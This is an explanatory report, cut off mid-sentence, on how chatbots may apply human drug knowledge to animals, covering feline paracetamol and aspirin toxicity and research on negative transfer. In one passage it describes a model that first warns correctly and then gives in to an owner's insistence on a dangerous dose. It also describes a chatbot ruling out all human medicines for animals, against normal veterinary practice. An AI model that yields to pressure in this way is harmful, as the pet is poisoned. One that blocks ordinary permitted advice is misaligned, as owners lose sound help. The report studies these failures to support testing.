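# Language models and veterinary drug advice: when human medical knowledge misleads

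## Why a drug that is safe for a person can be unsafe for an animal

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller for people but is poisonous to cats. If the owner of a limping cat asks a chatbot how much to give, the correct answer is none. A person's liver disposes of much of a dose by attaching a sugar acid to it, but a cat's liver has little capacity for that reaction. What the cat cannot clear turns into toxic products, which stop the blood from carrying oxygen and can destroy liver cells.

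A small amount of paracetamol can poison a cat. Hovda, in *Toxicoses From Human Analgesics in Animals*, an entry in the Merck Veterinary Manual, gives 40 to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) as the dose that generally poisons a cat, and adds that some cats fall ill at 10 mg/kg. A single 500 mg tablet gives a 4 kg cat 125 mg/kg. Scaling a human dose down to the cat's weight does not make it safe. A child's dose is 15 mg/kg, according to *Potential deleterious effects of paracetamol dose regime used in Nigeria*, which is still above the level at which some cats fall ill. *Efficacy of free glutathione and niosomal glutathione*, a study of treatments for poisoned cats, states that no dose is safe for them. It also reports that the usual cause of poisoning is an owner giving the drug without asking a vet first.

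Chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. More of the training text concerns human medicine than veterinary medicine. A model that applied human dosing rules to a cat would give a fluent answer with a dose, an interval and a daily maximum that were correct for a child but not for a cat.

### What a body does to a drug

A swallowed drug first enters the blood, mostly through the wall of the gut, in a process called absorption. The level of paracetamol in the blood usually peaks within an hour, or later if the tablet is a slow-release one. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, then alter the drug, chiefly in the liver. They often attach a water-soluble molecule to it so that the kidneys can pass the product into the urine or the liver can pass it into the bile, which is called excretion. These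 changes usually make a drug weaker and easier to remove, but some of the products are more toxic than the drug, and others provide the pain relief.

Species differ at each of these steps. Tramadol, an opioid painkiller, has a breakdown product that is more potent than the drug. Hovda notes that dogs make little of this product and a lot of another that does nothing for pain. Most species excrete naproxen through the kidneys, but dogs excrete it mainly in bile, and the gut then reabsorbs much of it. The number of enzymes also varies. The gene behind the sugar-acid reaction codes for nine enzymes in people, ten in dogs and two in cats, according to *Alpha-chloralose poisoning in cats in three Nordic countries*.

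The common measure of how fast a drug leaves the body is its half-life, the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half. If the body removes a constant fraction every hour, the share left after *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. Paracetamol has a half-life of about 2 hours in people, so when a second dose is taken six hours after the first, only about an eighth of the first remains.

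Naproxen has a half-life of 74 hours in dogs, so 80% of a dose remains after a day and the drug accumulates with daily tablets. Just after the *n*th dose, the body holds (1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*) times a single dose, where *r* is the fraction that remains from one dose to the next. With *r* at 0.80, a week of daily tablets brings the total to almost four doses. Hovda describes vomiting, tarry faeces and weakness after seven daily doses of 5.6 mg/kg; on this simplified arithmetic, the body held about 22 mg/kg just after the last dose.

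A drug with a long half-life in an animal can still be usable if it is given less often. Aspirin's half-life in cats is 37.5 hours, so the human dosing schedule is not acceptable for them, but vets have used it for long-term treatment of blood clots in cats by giving it only once every 72 hours, with mild side effects.

Doctors and vets often state doses per kilogram because the same amount of drug is more dilute in a larger body, but dividing by weight corrects only for size. A paracetamol dose of around 10 mg/kg is ordinary for a person and therapeutic for a dog, but dangerous for a cat. The table's figures for people come from *Potential deleterious effects of paracetamol dose regime used in Nigeria*, those for dogs from *N-Acetylcysteine and Its Immunomodulatory Properties in Humans and Domesticated Animals* and Hovda, and those for cats from Hovda. The conversions for people assume a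 weight of 70 kg.

| | Usual dose of paracetamol | Where poisoning begins |
|---|---|---|
| Adult person | 650–1,000 mg every 4–6 hours (about 9–14 mg/kg), up to a daily limit | Risk of liver damage rises above 7.5–10 g in a day (about 107–143 mg/kg) |
| Dog | 10 mg/kg every 12 hours | Above 100 mg/kg in one dose; lower with repeated doses |
| Cat | None | Generally 40–50 mg/kg; 10 mg/kg in some cats |

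Safe doses can't be converted from one animal species to another by a fixed ratio. Ibuprofen poisons cats at about half the dose that poisons dogs, while paracetamol can poison cats at a tenth of the dose. Ibuprofen is also more harmful to ferrets than to dogs at similar doses. Drug advice, whether from a person or a language model, therefore has to rely largely on facts about each drug in each species.

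### Human medicines in veterinary use

A contraindication is a reason not to give a drug to a certain patient or species. For example, paracetamol is contraindicated in cats. Vets lawfully give human medicines to animals every day, so a cautious designer who made a chatbot rule out all such medicines, as some might, would be contradicting normal veterinary practice.

Vets give human drugs to animals through extra-label use, also called off-label use, which means using an approved drug in a way that its label does not cover. Robinson, in *New Animal Drugs, Extralabel Drug Use, Compounded Drugs, and Generic Drugs*, lists a different dose, interval, route, indication or species as examples. United States law has allowed the practice since 1994, and *The Ins and Outs of Extra-Label Drug Use in Animals*, guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, sets out the conditions. A vet who knows the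 animal must order the treatment, and the animal's health must be under threat. As a rule, there must also be no approved animal drug with the same active ingredient in the required form and strength, unless the vet finds that drug ineffective. Stricter conditions protect the food supply, but for companion animals the FDA currently bars no approved drug from extra-label use, so the law relies on vets to know that paracetamol, for example, is unsafe for cats.

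Since January 2022, European rules have required vets to follow the terms on which regulators authorised a veterinary product. *Off-Label Use of Antibiotics in Small Animal Medicine* (Tarillion, Hertzsch and Richter, 2025) notes that this restricts even departures from the labelled dose.

Veterinarians rely on human drugs for an economic reason. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *FAQs about extralabel drug use* explain that approval is slow and expensive, and that an animal drug may earn back little of the cost. Companies therefore bring fewer drugs to market for animals than for people.

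How often vets prescribe human products varies by species and type of drug. Singleton, Sánchez-Vizcaíno and colleagues (2018), in *New approaches to pharmacosurveillance for monitoring prescription frequency, diversity, and co-prescription*, analysed records from 457 veterinary sites in the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2016. Products authorised only for people made up 5.1% of prescriptions for dogs, 2.8% for cats and 7.8% for rabbits. Parasite treatments, about a quarter of dogs' prescriptions, were almost never human products, but human products made up 34% of the stomach and gut drugs prescribed for dogs and 51% of those prescribed for cats.

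*Real world data of a veterinary teaching hospital in Japan* (Tanaka, Takizawa and colleagues, 2017) reports a far higher share, with human products making up 76% of 45,993 prescriptions. A single hospital that takes referred cases is a poor guide to ordinary practice. Tanaka and colleagues also cite surveys that put the share at 43% in Norway and 17% in Finland, and suggest that differences in regulation, available products and patients may explain the variation. Even the low British percentage amounts to roughly 63,000 prescriptions of human products for dogs in two years.

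A chatbot that followed the single rule would therefore contradict vets about metronidazole, tramadol and ranitidine, the human products that Singleton and colleagues found most often in dogs' prescriptions. For an owner acting alone, "ask a vet first" is sound advice and close to what the law requires. It is less useful to an owner who already has a prescription for gabapentin, a human drug for seizures and nerve pain, and wants to know whether the liquid version is suitable. Some gabapentin liquids contain the sweetener xylitol at 300 mg per millilitre, and Hovda gives 100 mg/kg as the toxic dose of xylitol for dogs. A 5 kg dog would reach that dose with less than 2 ml. The same entry warns that manufacturers often combine tramadol with paracetamol, which makes the combined tablet particularly dangerous to cats. In both cases, the name of the prescribed drug is not enough to tell whether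 the product is safe.

### How a language model comes to answer

Developers train a language model by giving it text and having it predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and patterns of argument. *ChatGPT in veterinary medicine* (Chu, 2024) explains to vets that this is the "pre-trained" in the name GPT. Further training then turns the predictor into a model that answers questions. Unless the model has a search tool or has been given a document, it generates a dose token by token from what its weights have retained, without looking anything up.

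Most sentences in a model's training text that give a dose of paracetamol are presumably about people, so the model might give the human dose when the patient is a cat. But the word "cat" in the question also affects the prediction, and the warning against giving cats paracetamol is well known. The error seems more likely with drugs and species that few pages discuss. This is only an inference from how training works, and it needs testing on actual models.

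To get better veterinary answers without changing a model's weights, developers can use retrieval, in which software fetches passages from a chosen source and gives them to the model before it answers. Chu describes an example, the Cornell Feline Health Center's CatGPT, which answers owners' questions using the centre's website and peer-reviewed publications.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records* (2024) applies it to assigning diagnosis codes to animals' records. Few veterinary language models were available, so the project turned to models trained on human clinical text. One of these was trained on more than 90 billion words, including 2.9 million notes on 2.4 million human patients. An earlier study, FasTag, had given reason to hope that human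 records could help with veterinary ones. Human medical knowledge is therefore useful for building veterinary models, though it may also cause errors.

### How much veterinary text there is

No one seems to have counted how much of a large model's training text is about veterinary drugs and how much is about human drugs, so the available numbers are all proxies.

The closest figures come from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who sorted three large collections of French documents by subject while building a medical language model (*Where Does the Signal Live?*). Health made up 5.2% of web pages and 7.8% of PDF files, while pets and animals made up 1.5% and 1.0%. On Wikipedia, pets and animals had the larger share, at 4.6% compared with 1.5% for health, probably because an encyclopedia has so many articles on animal species.

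"Pets and animals" covers much more than veterinary medicine, so the veterinary share must be smaller than these figures, though some veterinary pages may have ended up under health. Health is also a broad heading. When Huang and colleagues subdivided the health pages, only 3.0% concerned drugs, trials and regulation, while 19.9% concerned patient education and lifestyle.

The web contains an enormous amount of medical text, and the veterinary research literature is small by comparison. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, filtered a medical collection of 433 billion tokens from 24 trillion tokens of web text. Christopher and Marusic (2013), in *Geographic trends in research output and citations in veterinary medicine*, counted 163,250 veterinary articles from 1996 to 2010 in Scopus, a database of academic journals. Annual output more than doubled over that period,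 from 8,815 articles to 19,077. Journals devoted to small animals such as dogs and cats published 1,280 of the 2010 articles, although general veterinary journals also cover those species.

Chu reports a larger gap in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, where 2,062 articles from 2023 mentioned ChatGPT, while a search for ChatGPT together with "veterinary" returned 14 results up to May 2024. That ratio of more than a hundred to one measures how many researchers were writing about chatbots and is a weak guide to how much text exists on drugs.

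Veterinary evidence, where it exists, is also weaker. *Deficiencies of effectiveness of intervention studies in veterinary medicine* includes a pilot comparison of a leading American medical journal and a leading American veterinary journal over the first half of 2006. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance and so give the most reliable comparison, made up 29 of 42 treatment studies in the medical journal and 8 of 27 in the veterinary one. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that a model with access to every veterinary paper would still find fewer firm answers than it would in human medicine.

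Most tests of medical AI concern human medicine. *PetQA* (2026) addresses this gap with 10,076 written questions and another 8,751 with images, all in Korean and with reference answers from veterinary experts. When there are few veterinary tests, a model can score well on medicine in general while its mistakes about animals go unnoticed.

The imbalance in the text is a reason to expect language models to apply human drug knowledge to animals in ways that harm them, but it does not show whether they do so, how often, or what prevents it.

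## What negative transfer means, and which errors it does not cover

Negative transfer occurs when knowledge learned in one domain makes performance in another domain worse than it would be without that knowledge. An example would be a chatbot that recommends the human dose of paracetamol for a cat because it was trained on so much text about human medicine. If the chatbot reached the same dose through a multiplication error, or by giving in to an insistent owner, the error would not be negative transfer and would need a different fix.

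### The formal definition

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, date the first study of the problem in machine learning to 2005. Descriptions stayed informal until Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, put the idea into an inequality. Transfer is negative when

*R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) > *R*(*A*(∅, *T*))

*S* is the source data (text about human medicine), and *T* is the target data (text about veterinary medicine). *A* is the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a model, so *A*(*S*, *T*) is the model trained on both. ∅ is the empty set, so *A*(∅, *T*) is the model trained on the veterinary text alone. *R* is the target error, a model's average penalty per veterinary question. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *R* is the share of answers that are wrong.

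Wang and colleagues define the negative transfer gap as a model's error rate when its training includes data from another field, minus its error rate when trained without that data. Suppose a model trained on human medicine gets 12% of veterinary questions wrong, and an otherwise identical model trained without it gets 9% wrong. The gap is 3 percentage points, so the transfer is negative. If the second model got 20% wrong, the gap would be −8 points and the transfer would be positive.

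Wang and colleagues compare the same algorithm with and without the source data, which avoids two problems. If they compared the best model that any algorithm can make from both sets of data with the best that any can make from the target data alone, negative transfer would be impossible, because one of the available algorithms ignores the source data and so does no worse. If they compared a particular algorithm, given both sets of data, with the best possible algorithm given only the target data, a bad algorithm would count as a case of negative transfer even if it ignored the source data.

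Venkataraman, Lopez Pineda and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison between human and veterinary medicine in *FasTag*. They trained programs to sort clinical notes into 17 broad disease categories, using 89,591 veterinary records from a teaching hospital in Colorado and 52,722 human records from a hospital in Boston. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of assigned categories that were correct with the share of correct categories that the program found. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the scores on veterinary notes.

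| Method | Trained on veterinary records | Trained on veterinary and human records | Effect of the human records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests) | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.61 | 0.62 | +0.01 |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, notes first reduced to medical terms | 0.75 | 0.76 | +0.01 |

The human records hurt only the neural network working on full notes, and the harm disappeared when software first reduced the notes to standard medical terms. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, but the drop of 0.05 shows that human medical text can make a veterinary program worse. It does not show that the difference in species was responsible, because the human patients were in critical care, the animals were at a referral hospital, and the two hospitals coded their records differently. The task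 also involved no drug doses.

### What makes transfer negative

Zhang and colleagues name four factors in negative transfer. The most basic is divergence, or how much the source and target domains differ. Another is the algorithm, since some methods are better at discarding source material that does not apply. The other two are the quality of the source data and of the target data. Noisy data in either domain can leave a model with unreliable knowledge.

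Wang and colleagues also stress the amount of labelled target data, meaning examples that come with the right answer. In one experiment they trained an image classifier on product photographs and tested it on photographs from a digital camera, after adding noise to about 90% of the product images and giving about 90% of them random labels. With no labelled camera photographs, the damaged source data still improved accuracy by 9.7 points, because the classifier had almost nothing else to learn from. When 10% of the camera photographs in its training set were labelled, the same source data lowered accuracy by 18.4 points. Whether source data does harm therefore depends on how well the model would perform without it.

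Little veterinary text exists, so a model trained on it alone would probably perform poorly. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, a 2020 study of models trained only on biomedical text, argues that mixing in text from other fields makes sense when the target field has little of its own. Across all veterinary questions, human medical knowledge probably does more good than harm. For example, it helps a model tell a dog's owner what an enzyme does or how to clean a wound.

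Transfer can help on average and still do harm in some cases. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) measured how further training on a task in one language affected performance on the same task in other languages. The average effect was positive, but performance fell by at least one percentage point in 7.1% of cases. The target error *R* is also an average, so its value depends on which veterinary questions are included. For drug safety, the informative questions are those whose answers differ between humans and animals.

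Research on current language models suggests that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of model. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) varied the types of task used to adapt models to a specialised field. In the neuroscience experiments, one interfering task type cancelled most of the others' contribution on two of three reasoning targets. The pattern of help and harm held across two model families and a 53-fold range of model sizes, but it changed with the body of text. This is consistent with *FasTag* if two language models are much more alike than a neural network and a decision tree.

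### Rarer questions and changed answers

Machine learning researchers call it distribution shift when the cases a model handles in use differ from those in its training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer to each stays the same, as when a chatbot trained mostly on questions about people is used on a pet website. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, "How much paracetamol per kilogram?" has different answers for a child and a cat.

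A model could score well overall and still be wrong about every cat. Suppose that 98 of 100 passages about dosing concern people and two concern cats, and that the cat's answer always differs from the human one. A predictor that ignores the species and always gives the human answer is right 98 times out of 100, but it is wrong about both cats and would be wrong every time on a website for cat owners. Using the species would raise its overall accuracy by two percentage points, so training for average accuracy only weakly favors learning to do so.

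The statements "paracetamol has a safe dose for people" and "paracetamol has no safe dose for cats" are both true, and they seem to conflict only when the species is missing. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) traces many changes in the correct answer in tabular data to missing variables like this. A real chatbot does receive the word "cat", and if it gives the species full weight, cats are just a rarer input. If it gives the species too little weight, it behaves as though the species were missing, and the correct answer appears to have changed.

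The second situation, in which the answers change, is much more dangerous. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the source images but left the labels correct, they found no negative transfer, even with noise in every image. Wu and He (2020), in *Continuous Transfer Learning with Label-informed Distribution Alignment*, prove that errors can be unavoidable when the answers change. If a predictor makes no errors in the source domain, and both domains contain exactly the same inputs with yes-or-no answers, its error in the target domain is at least the difference between the two domains' shares of "yes". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten drugs all have a safe dose for people but only six have one for cats. A predictor that sees only the drug's name and is always right for people must be wrong about at least four of the ten for cats.

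*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning system, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the right answers. The system needs new information, such as new labelled examples. A model cannot work out from human doses alone that paracetamol is poisonous to cats.

Some veterinary drugs have no human use, so there is no human answer to compare. Chen and Xia show that older definitions of concept shift fail when one domain contains inputs that the other lacks. Their definition compares each input mainly with its near neighbours in the other domain. For a painkiller sold only for dogs, the neighbour might be a related human painkiller, and a model could give that drug's dose instead.

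### Two substitutes for a missing twin

To apply the formal definition to a chatbot, researchers would need to compare it with a model that had the same design and training, but without the human medical text. No such model exists for a leading chatbot. To make one, a developer would have to remove that text and repeat the training at great expense. It is also unclear what to remove, since a veterinary page that explains why a human painkiller kills cats is partly about human medicine. The comparison is feasible at a small scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without text on one subject.

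One substitute is to compare two models that share a base, only one of which has had extra training in human medicine. *PetQA* includes such a pair, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B. If the medically trained model does worse on animal questions, the extra training may be the cause.

Further training of any kind changes a model, so a gain or loss after medical training is not necessarily due to the medical content. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) controlled for this by also training its base model on unrelated social science questions. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap between General-purpose and Specialized Language* (2026) used randomly chosen German web pages as its control, only 0.89% of them medical. The model trained on those pages outperformed its base model, and in three of eight settings it also beat the models trained on medical text.

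Further training can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training* (2020) compared BERT, an early language model, with a version further trained on biomedical articles. The biomedical version's error on general language tasks was 7.64% higher in relative terms. A model further trained on medical text might likewise answer questions about cats less accurately because it has lost facts about cats, not because it has applied a rule from human medicine to them.

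Extra medical text also does not guarantee extra medical knowledge. When *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) doubled the medical training examples from 50,000 to 100,000, one small model, Gemma-3-4B, lost 2.30 points on a clinical test, while another, Kanana-1.5-8B, hardly changed. Researchers therefore need to check that the medical sibling is better at human medicine. Even if it is, both siblings inherit a great deal of human medical knowledge from their shared base model. If that model already applies a human rule to cats, both siblings will make the mistake, and the difference between them will be zero.

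The other substitute is behavioural and needs only one model. A conflict item is a test question whose correct answer for the animal is the opposite of the correct answer for a person, and an agreement item is one where the two answers are the same. The excess error is the error rate on conflict items minus the rate on agreement items. A model that gets 19% of conflict items and 4% of agreement items wrong has an excess error of 15 percentage points. Conflict items can also detect over-warning, where a model calls a treatment dangerous when it is safe and useful for the animal.

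Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used a similar design for human diagnosis. They built 5,383 pairs of cases, each with an ordinary case and a near copy in which a few changed details point to a different disease. They counted how often a model that had diagnosed the ordinary case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered one. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, did so 51.87% of the time. The figure is weak evidence about cats, since the pairs were deliberately difficult and a changed symptom is easier to overlook than a changed species. But the method would also work for cats, with a question about a person as the ordinary case and the same question about a cat as the altered one.

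A behavioural test works on any chatbot, including those whose weights are secret. But conflict items, where the right answers for humans and animals differ, may be harder for some other reason, such as involving rarer drugs. It would help to match them for difficulty with the other items, and to check whether the wrong answers are the ones that would be right for humans. Even a well-matched test would leave some doubt about what caused the errors.

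### Errors that can look the same

A tester can rarely tell from a single wrong answer what caused it. Besides negative transfer, five faults can produce an answer that happens to match the one for a human patient, and the tester can often tell them apart by changing the question.

Of the errors that negative transfer does not cover, plain ignorance is the closest to it. Suppose an owner asks how much ibuprofen to give a ferret, and a model that has learned almost nothing about ferrets fills the gap with a child's dose. Under the formal definition, whether this is negative transfer depends on what an otherwise identical model without human medical knowledge would have done. If that model would have answered "I don't know", the human knowledge did harm, but if it would have given an equally dangerous dose, ignorance is the better explanation.

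Models also invent facts and references. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered 67 veterinary questions and supported their answers with quotations from research articles. The share of quotations that matched the source word for word ranged from 42% for Mistral Small 4 to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although some mismatches may have been shortened quotations. An invented reference can also accompany a dose borrowed from human medicine. For example, a model might tell an owner that a feline formulary, which lists drugs and doses for cats, gives paracetamol at 15 mg/kg, when the reference is invented and the number is a child's dose. Asking the model several times may help distinguish a made-up number from a borrowed human dose, because the made-up number would probably vary between answers while the human dose would recur.

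An arithmetic error can produce a human dose by coincidence. At 10 mg/kg, a 5 kg dog should get 50 mg of paracetamol. A model that misplaces the decimal point gives 500 mg, which is the amount in one ordinary human tablet. For this dog it is 100 mg/kg, the level above which a single dose poisons dogs. A tester can tell the two errors apart by changing the dog's weight to 7 kg. The misplaced decimal point then produces 700 mg, while a model that is recommending the human tablet still gives 500 mg.

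Sometimes the model gives the right answer first, then changes it under pressure from the user. An owner might reply to a warning about paracetamol by insisting that a children's doctor approved 15 mg/kg for any patient of that size. If the model then agrees, its final answer is the human dose, but the owner supplied it. Asking the question in a new conversation shows whether the model answers correctly without the pressure. Human medical knowledge could still contribute to the error if the model accepts claims more readily when they are true of people, so the tester should also apply the same pressure with a claim that is false for both people and animals.

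A model may also give a dose whenever a user asks for one. The question "How much paracetamol for a 4 kg cat?" implies that some amount is right, and a model may supply a number even though it correctly answers "no" when asked whether cats can have paracetamol. A tester can check for this by asking for a dose of rat poison, which has no safe use in people or cats. If the model gives a number there too, it has a general problem with dosing requests that does not come from human medicine.

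### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about negative transfer in veterinary drug advice rests on four premises:

1. For some drugs, the correct answer for a person is dangerous for an animal.
2. Language models know human medicine better than veterinary medicine.
3. When the two conflict, models tend to give the human answer.
4. People act on that answer, and animals come to harm.

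Paracetamol alone makes the first premise true, but it is unclear how many other drugs behave like it and how often owners ask about them. The imbalance in training text supports the second premise, though a model can still learn a short, often repeated warning very well, such as the one about cats and paracetamol.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which does not follow from the first two. A model could have learned far more about people than about cats and still use the word "cat" to pick out the right facts. Its training in human pharmacology might even help it work out why the cat is an exception. However, knowledge has been misapplied in this way before. *MedEinst* is one precedent, and *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes another in programs that write software. Some of those programs' failures came from stored experience that looked similar to the new task but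 did not apply to it, and others came from using a successful method where it did not belong.

The fourth premise depends more on the owner than on the model, because the owner may ignore the answer, check it with a vet or have no paracetamol in the house.

Suppose owners ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about drugs for animals, and in 5% of them the answer for a human patient would be dangerous for the animal. If the chatbot gives the human answer to 10% of those 5,000 questions, and a fifth of the owners who receive it act on it, 100 animals get a dangerous dose. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure each of them.

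The second premise offers an explanation for the errors, but it is not part of the calculation. If a test showed that a chatbot gave the human answer in 10% of conflicts, the danger to animals would be the same whatever the reason. The explanation matters for the choice of remedy. Supplying veterinary text may help a model if human medical knowledge is interfering with the little it has learned about cats. It may do much less for a model that can already identify the danger but gives a dose because the owner asked for one.

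## Medicines that cats and dogs cannot break down or keep out of the brain

The ordinary dosing rules for paracetamol and several other human medicines fail in cats or dogs. Aspirin and permethrin are similarly dangerous to cats because one of the ways their liver disposes of drugs is weak. Ibuprofen and naproxen cause stomach ulcers in dogs. Dogs lack the genes for another liver enzyme, which affects the blood-pressure drug hydralazine. Many collies cannot keep the worming drug ivermectin or the diarrhoea remedy loperamide out of the brain. The steroid prednisone often fails to treat cats, though it rarely poisons them.

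### Paracetamol in cats

The sugar-acid reaction that works so poorly in cats is called glucuronidation. The human liver can also make paracetamol harmless by attaching sulfate to it. *Common UGT1A6 Variant Alleles Determine Acetaminophen Pharmacokinetics in Man* reports that glucuronidation produces more than half of the drug's breakdown products in human urine, and that the enzyme UGT1A6 seems to contribute most to this reaction at ordinary doses.

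Cats carry the gene for UGT1A6, but it does not work. In *Molecular genetic basis for deficient acetaminophen glucuronidation by cats* (2000), Court and Greenblatt found five disabling mutations in one cat's copy of the gene and the same mutations in five unrelated cats. They also found no UGT1A6 messenger RNA, which cells make when they read a gene, in the livers of four cats. In *Evolution of a Major Drug Metabolizing Enzyme Defect in the Domestic Cat* (2011), Shrestha, Reed and colleagues found four of the mutations in all 18 kinds of cat they sequenced, including lions and tigers. The gene must have stopped working before these lineages separated, more than about 11 million years ago.

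Shrestha and colleagues suggest that early cats could lose the enzyme without much harm because they ate almost no plants and so took in few plant toxins. Every species in which the researchers found a broken gene lives mainly on meat. Members of the weasel family also live mainly on meat, but their gene is intact, so diet may have allowed the loss without making it inevitable. The gene also works in dogs.

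To see how much the loss matters, Court and Greenblatt compared liver extracts from four cats, four dogs and four people in *Molecular basis for deficient acetaminophen glucuronidation in cats* (1997). The speed of an enzyme depends on how much drug is present:

*v* = *V*max × *C* / (*K*m + *C*)

Here *v* is the speed of the reaction, *C* is the concentration of the drug, *V*max is the enzyme's top speed, and *K*m is the concentration at which it runs at half that speed. The last column gives the formula's result at 0.1 millimolar (15 mg per litre), a typical blood level in a person after an ordinary dose. Speeds are in nanomoles per minute per milligram of liver protein.

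| | *V*max | *K*m (millimolar) | Speed at 0.1 millimolar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.006 |
| Person | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.039 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

At that level, cat liver extract works about six times more slowly than human extract and about seventy times more slowly than dog extract. These figures come from a handful of livers and cover only the more drug-sensitive of the two components that Court and Greenblatt detected, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the figures were considerably off.

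Because glucuronidation is so slow in cats, they have to rely on sulfate, and that route soon reaches its limit. *The toxicity and biotransformation of single doses of acetaminophen* (Savides and colleagues, 1984) showed this in live animals. Cats received 20, 60 or 120 mg/kg and dogs 100, 200 or 500 mg/kg, chosen to cause no, mild and severe illness in each species. As the dose rose, sulfate products made up a smaller share of what the cats excreted, and the drug's half-life lengthened at each step. In dogs, the half-life was the same at 100 and 200 mg/kg and nearly tripled at 500 mg/kg.

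Paracetamol that neither route processes can become toxic. Liver enzymes oxidise a small part of every dose to a reactive substance called NAPQI. *Efficacy of free glutathione and niosomal glutathione* explains that the protective molecule glutathione normally binds NAPQI so that the body can excrete it. When glutathione runs out, NAPQI damages liver cells, and the main danger for people is liver failure.

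In cats, the damage usually appears first in the blood. According to Hovda, within a few hours much of the haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, turns into methaemoglobin, which cannot carry oxygen. The cat's gums turn brown, it breathes fast and grows weak, and its face or paws may swell. Clumps of damaged haemoglobin, called Heinz bodies, then appear in the red cells, and the body may destroy those cells, leaving the cat anaemic.

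McConkey (2008), in *The Mechanism of Acetaminophen-Induced Methemoglobinemia in Dogs and Cats*, exposed red blood cells to paracetamol, NAPQI and another breakdown product, para-aminophenol. Only para-aminophenol produced much methaemoglobin at concentrations that could occur in an animal, although researchers had long blamed NAPQI for the blood damage too. The liver makes para-aminophenol by removing an acetyl group from paracetamol. Rats and mice can put the group back with an enzyme called N-acetyltransferase. Cat liver did this at about a seventh of the maximum rate in rat liver, and dog liver did not do it at all.

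Dogs tolerate far more paracetamol than cats, even though they are worse at reversing the reaction and their red cells are no more resistant to para-aminophenol. In McConkey's experiment, an hour's exposure to para-aminophenol converted 67% of the haemoglobin in dog cells to methaemoglobin, compared with 61% in cat cells and 27% in rat cells. Dogs probably tolerate more because their fast glucuronidation leaves much less paracetamol to turn into para-aminophenol. Hovda's figures fit this explanation, since methaemoglobin appears in dogs only above 200 mg/kg.

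ASPCApro's *Acetaminophen and Cats* says cats are also sensitive to paracetamol because the structure of their haemoglobin makes it more easily damaged by oxidation than dogs' haemoglobin. McConkey's cell experiment does not support this explanation for methaemoglobin, though the explanation might still hold for Heinz bodies. McConkey also bred mice without N-acetyltransferase, and paracetamol did not reliably damage their blood, so a cat's vulnerability probably depends on several weaknesses together.

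The antidote is N-acetylcysteine, as in people. It helps the body make more glutathione and binds the toxic products directly. Hovda lists a first dose of 140 mg/kg, followed by 70 mg/kg every six hours. Vets may add methylene blue, which turns methaemoglobin back into haemoglobin. Rumbeiha, Lin and Oehme (1995), in *Comparison of N-acetylcysteine and methylene blue*, tested the two drugs separately and together in groups of six cats given 120 mg/kg of paracetamol. They noticed that males seemed more susceptible than females.

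Another treatment, the stomach drug cimetidine, could make a cat worse. It was first proposed because it inhibits some of the liver enzymes that make NAPQI and so might slow its production, but it also inhibits the cat's already weak N-acetyltransferase. McConkey confirmed this in cat liver extracts and advised against using the drug. Doctors have since stopped using cimetidine for human paracetamol poisoning as well.

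The rule that no dose of acetaminophen is safe for cats is firmer than the evidence on the dose at which poisoning starts. Cats given 20 mg/kg in the experiment by Savides and colleagues showed no effects, but clinical reports describe cats that fell ill at 10 mg/kg. A few healthy laboratory cats cannot represent every pet, and owners cannot tell which cats are sensitive. Telling owners never to give it is therefore sensible, even though some cats would survive a small dose unharmed.

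### How a human schedule makes aspirin accumulate in cats

Within an hour or two, the body turns aspirin into salicylic acid, which produces most of the drug's effect. The liver removes salicylic acid partly by glucuronidation, so it lingers in cats. The half-life of salicylic acid in people is about 6 hours, according to the aspirin label wording in eCFR, the online edition of United States federal regulations. For cats, EMEA's *Acetylsalicylic Acid, Sodium Acetylsalicylate, Acetylsalicylic Acid DL-Lysine and Carbasalate Calcium* (1999), a report by the European medicines regulator, gives 37.5 hours, the same as Hovda. For dogs, EMEA gives about 6 hours after an injection, while Lefebvre and Reynolds (2007), in *A Cat is Not a Dog*, give 8.6 hours.

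NHS's *What aspirin is for* tells adults in pain to take one to three 300 mg tablets, to wait at least four hours between doses, and to take no more than four doses a day. Four evenly spaced doses are six hours apart. With regular dosing, the amount in the body climbs until each dose replaces exactly what the body has removed since the last one. StatPearls, a medical reference work, gives the ratio between that final level and a single dose as one divided by the fraction removed in one interval:

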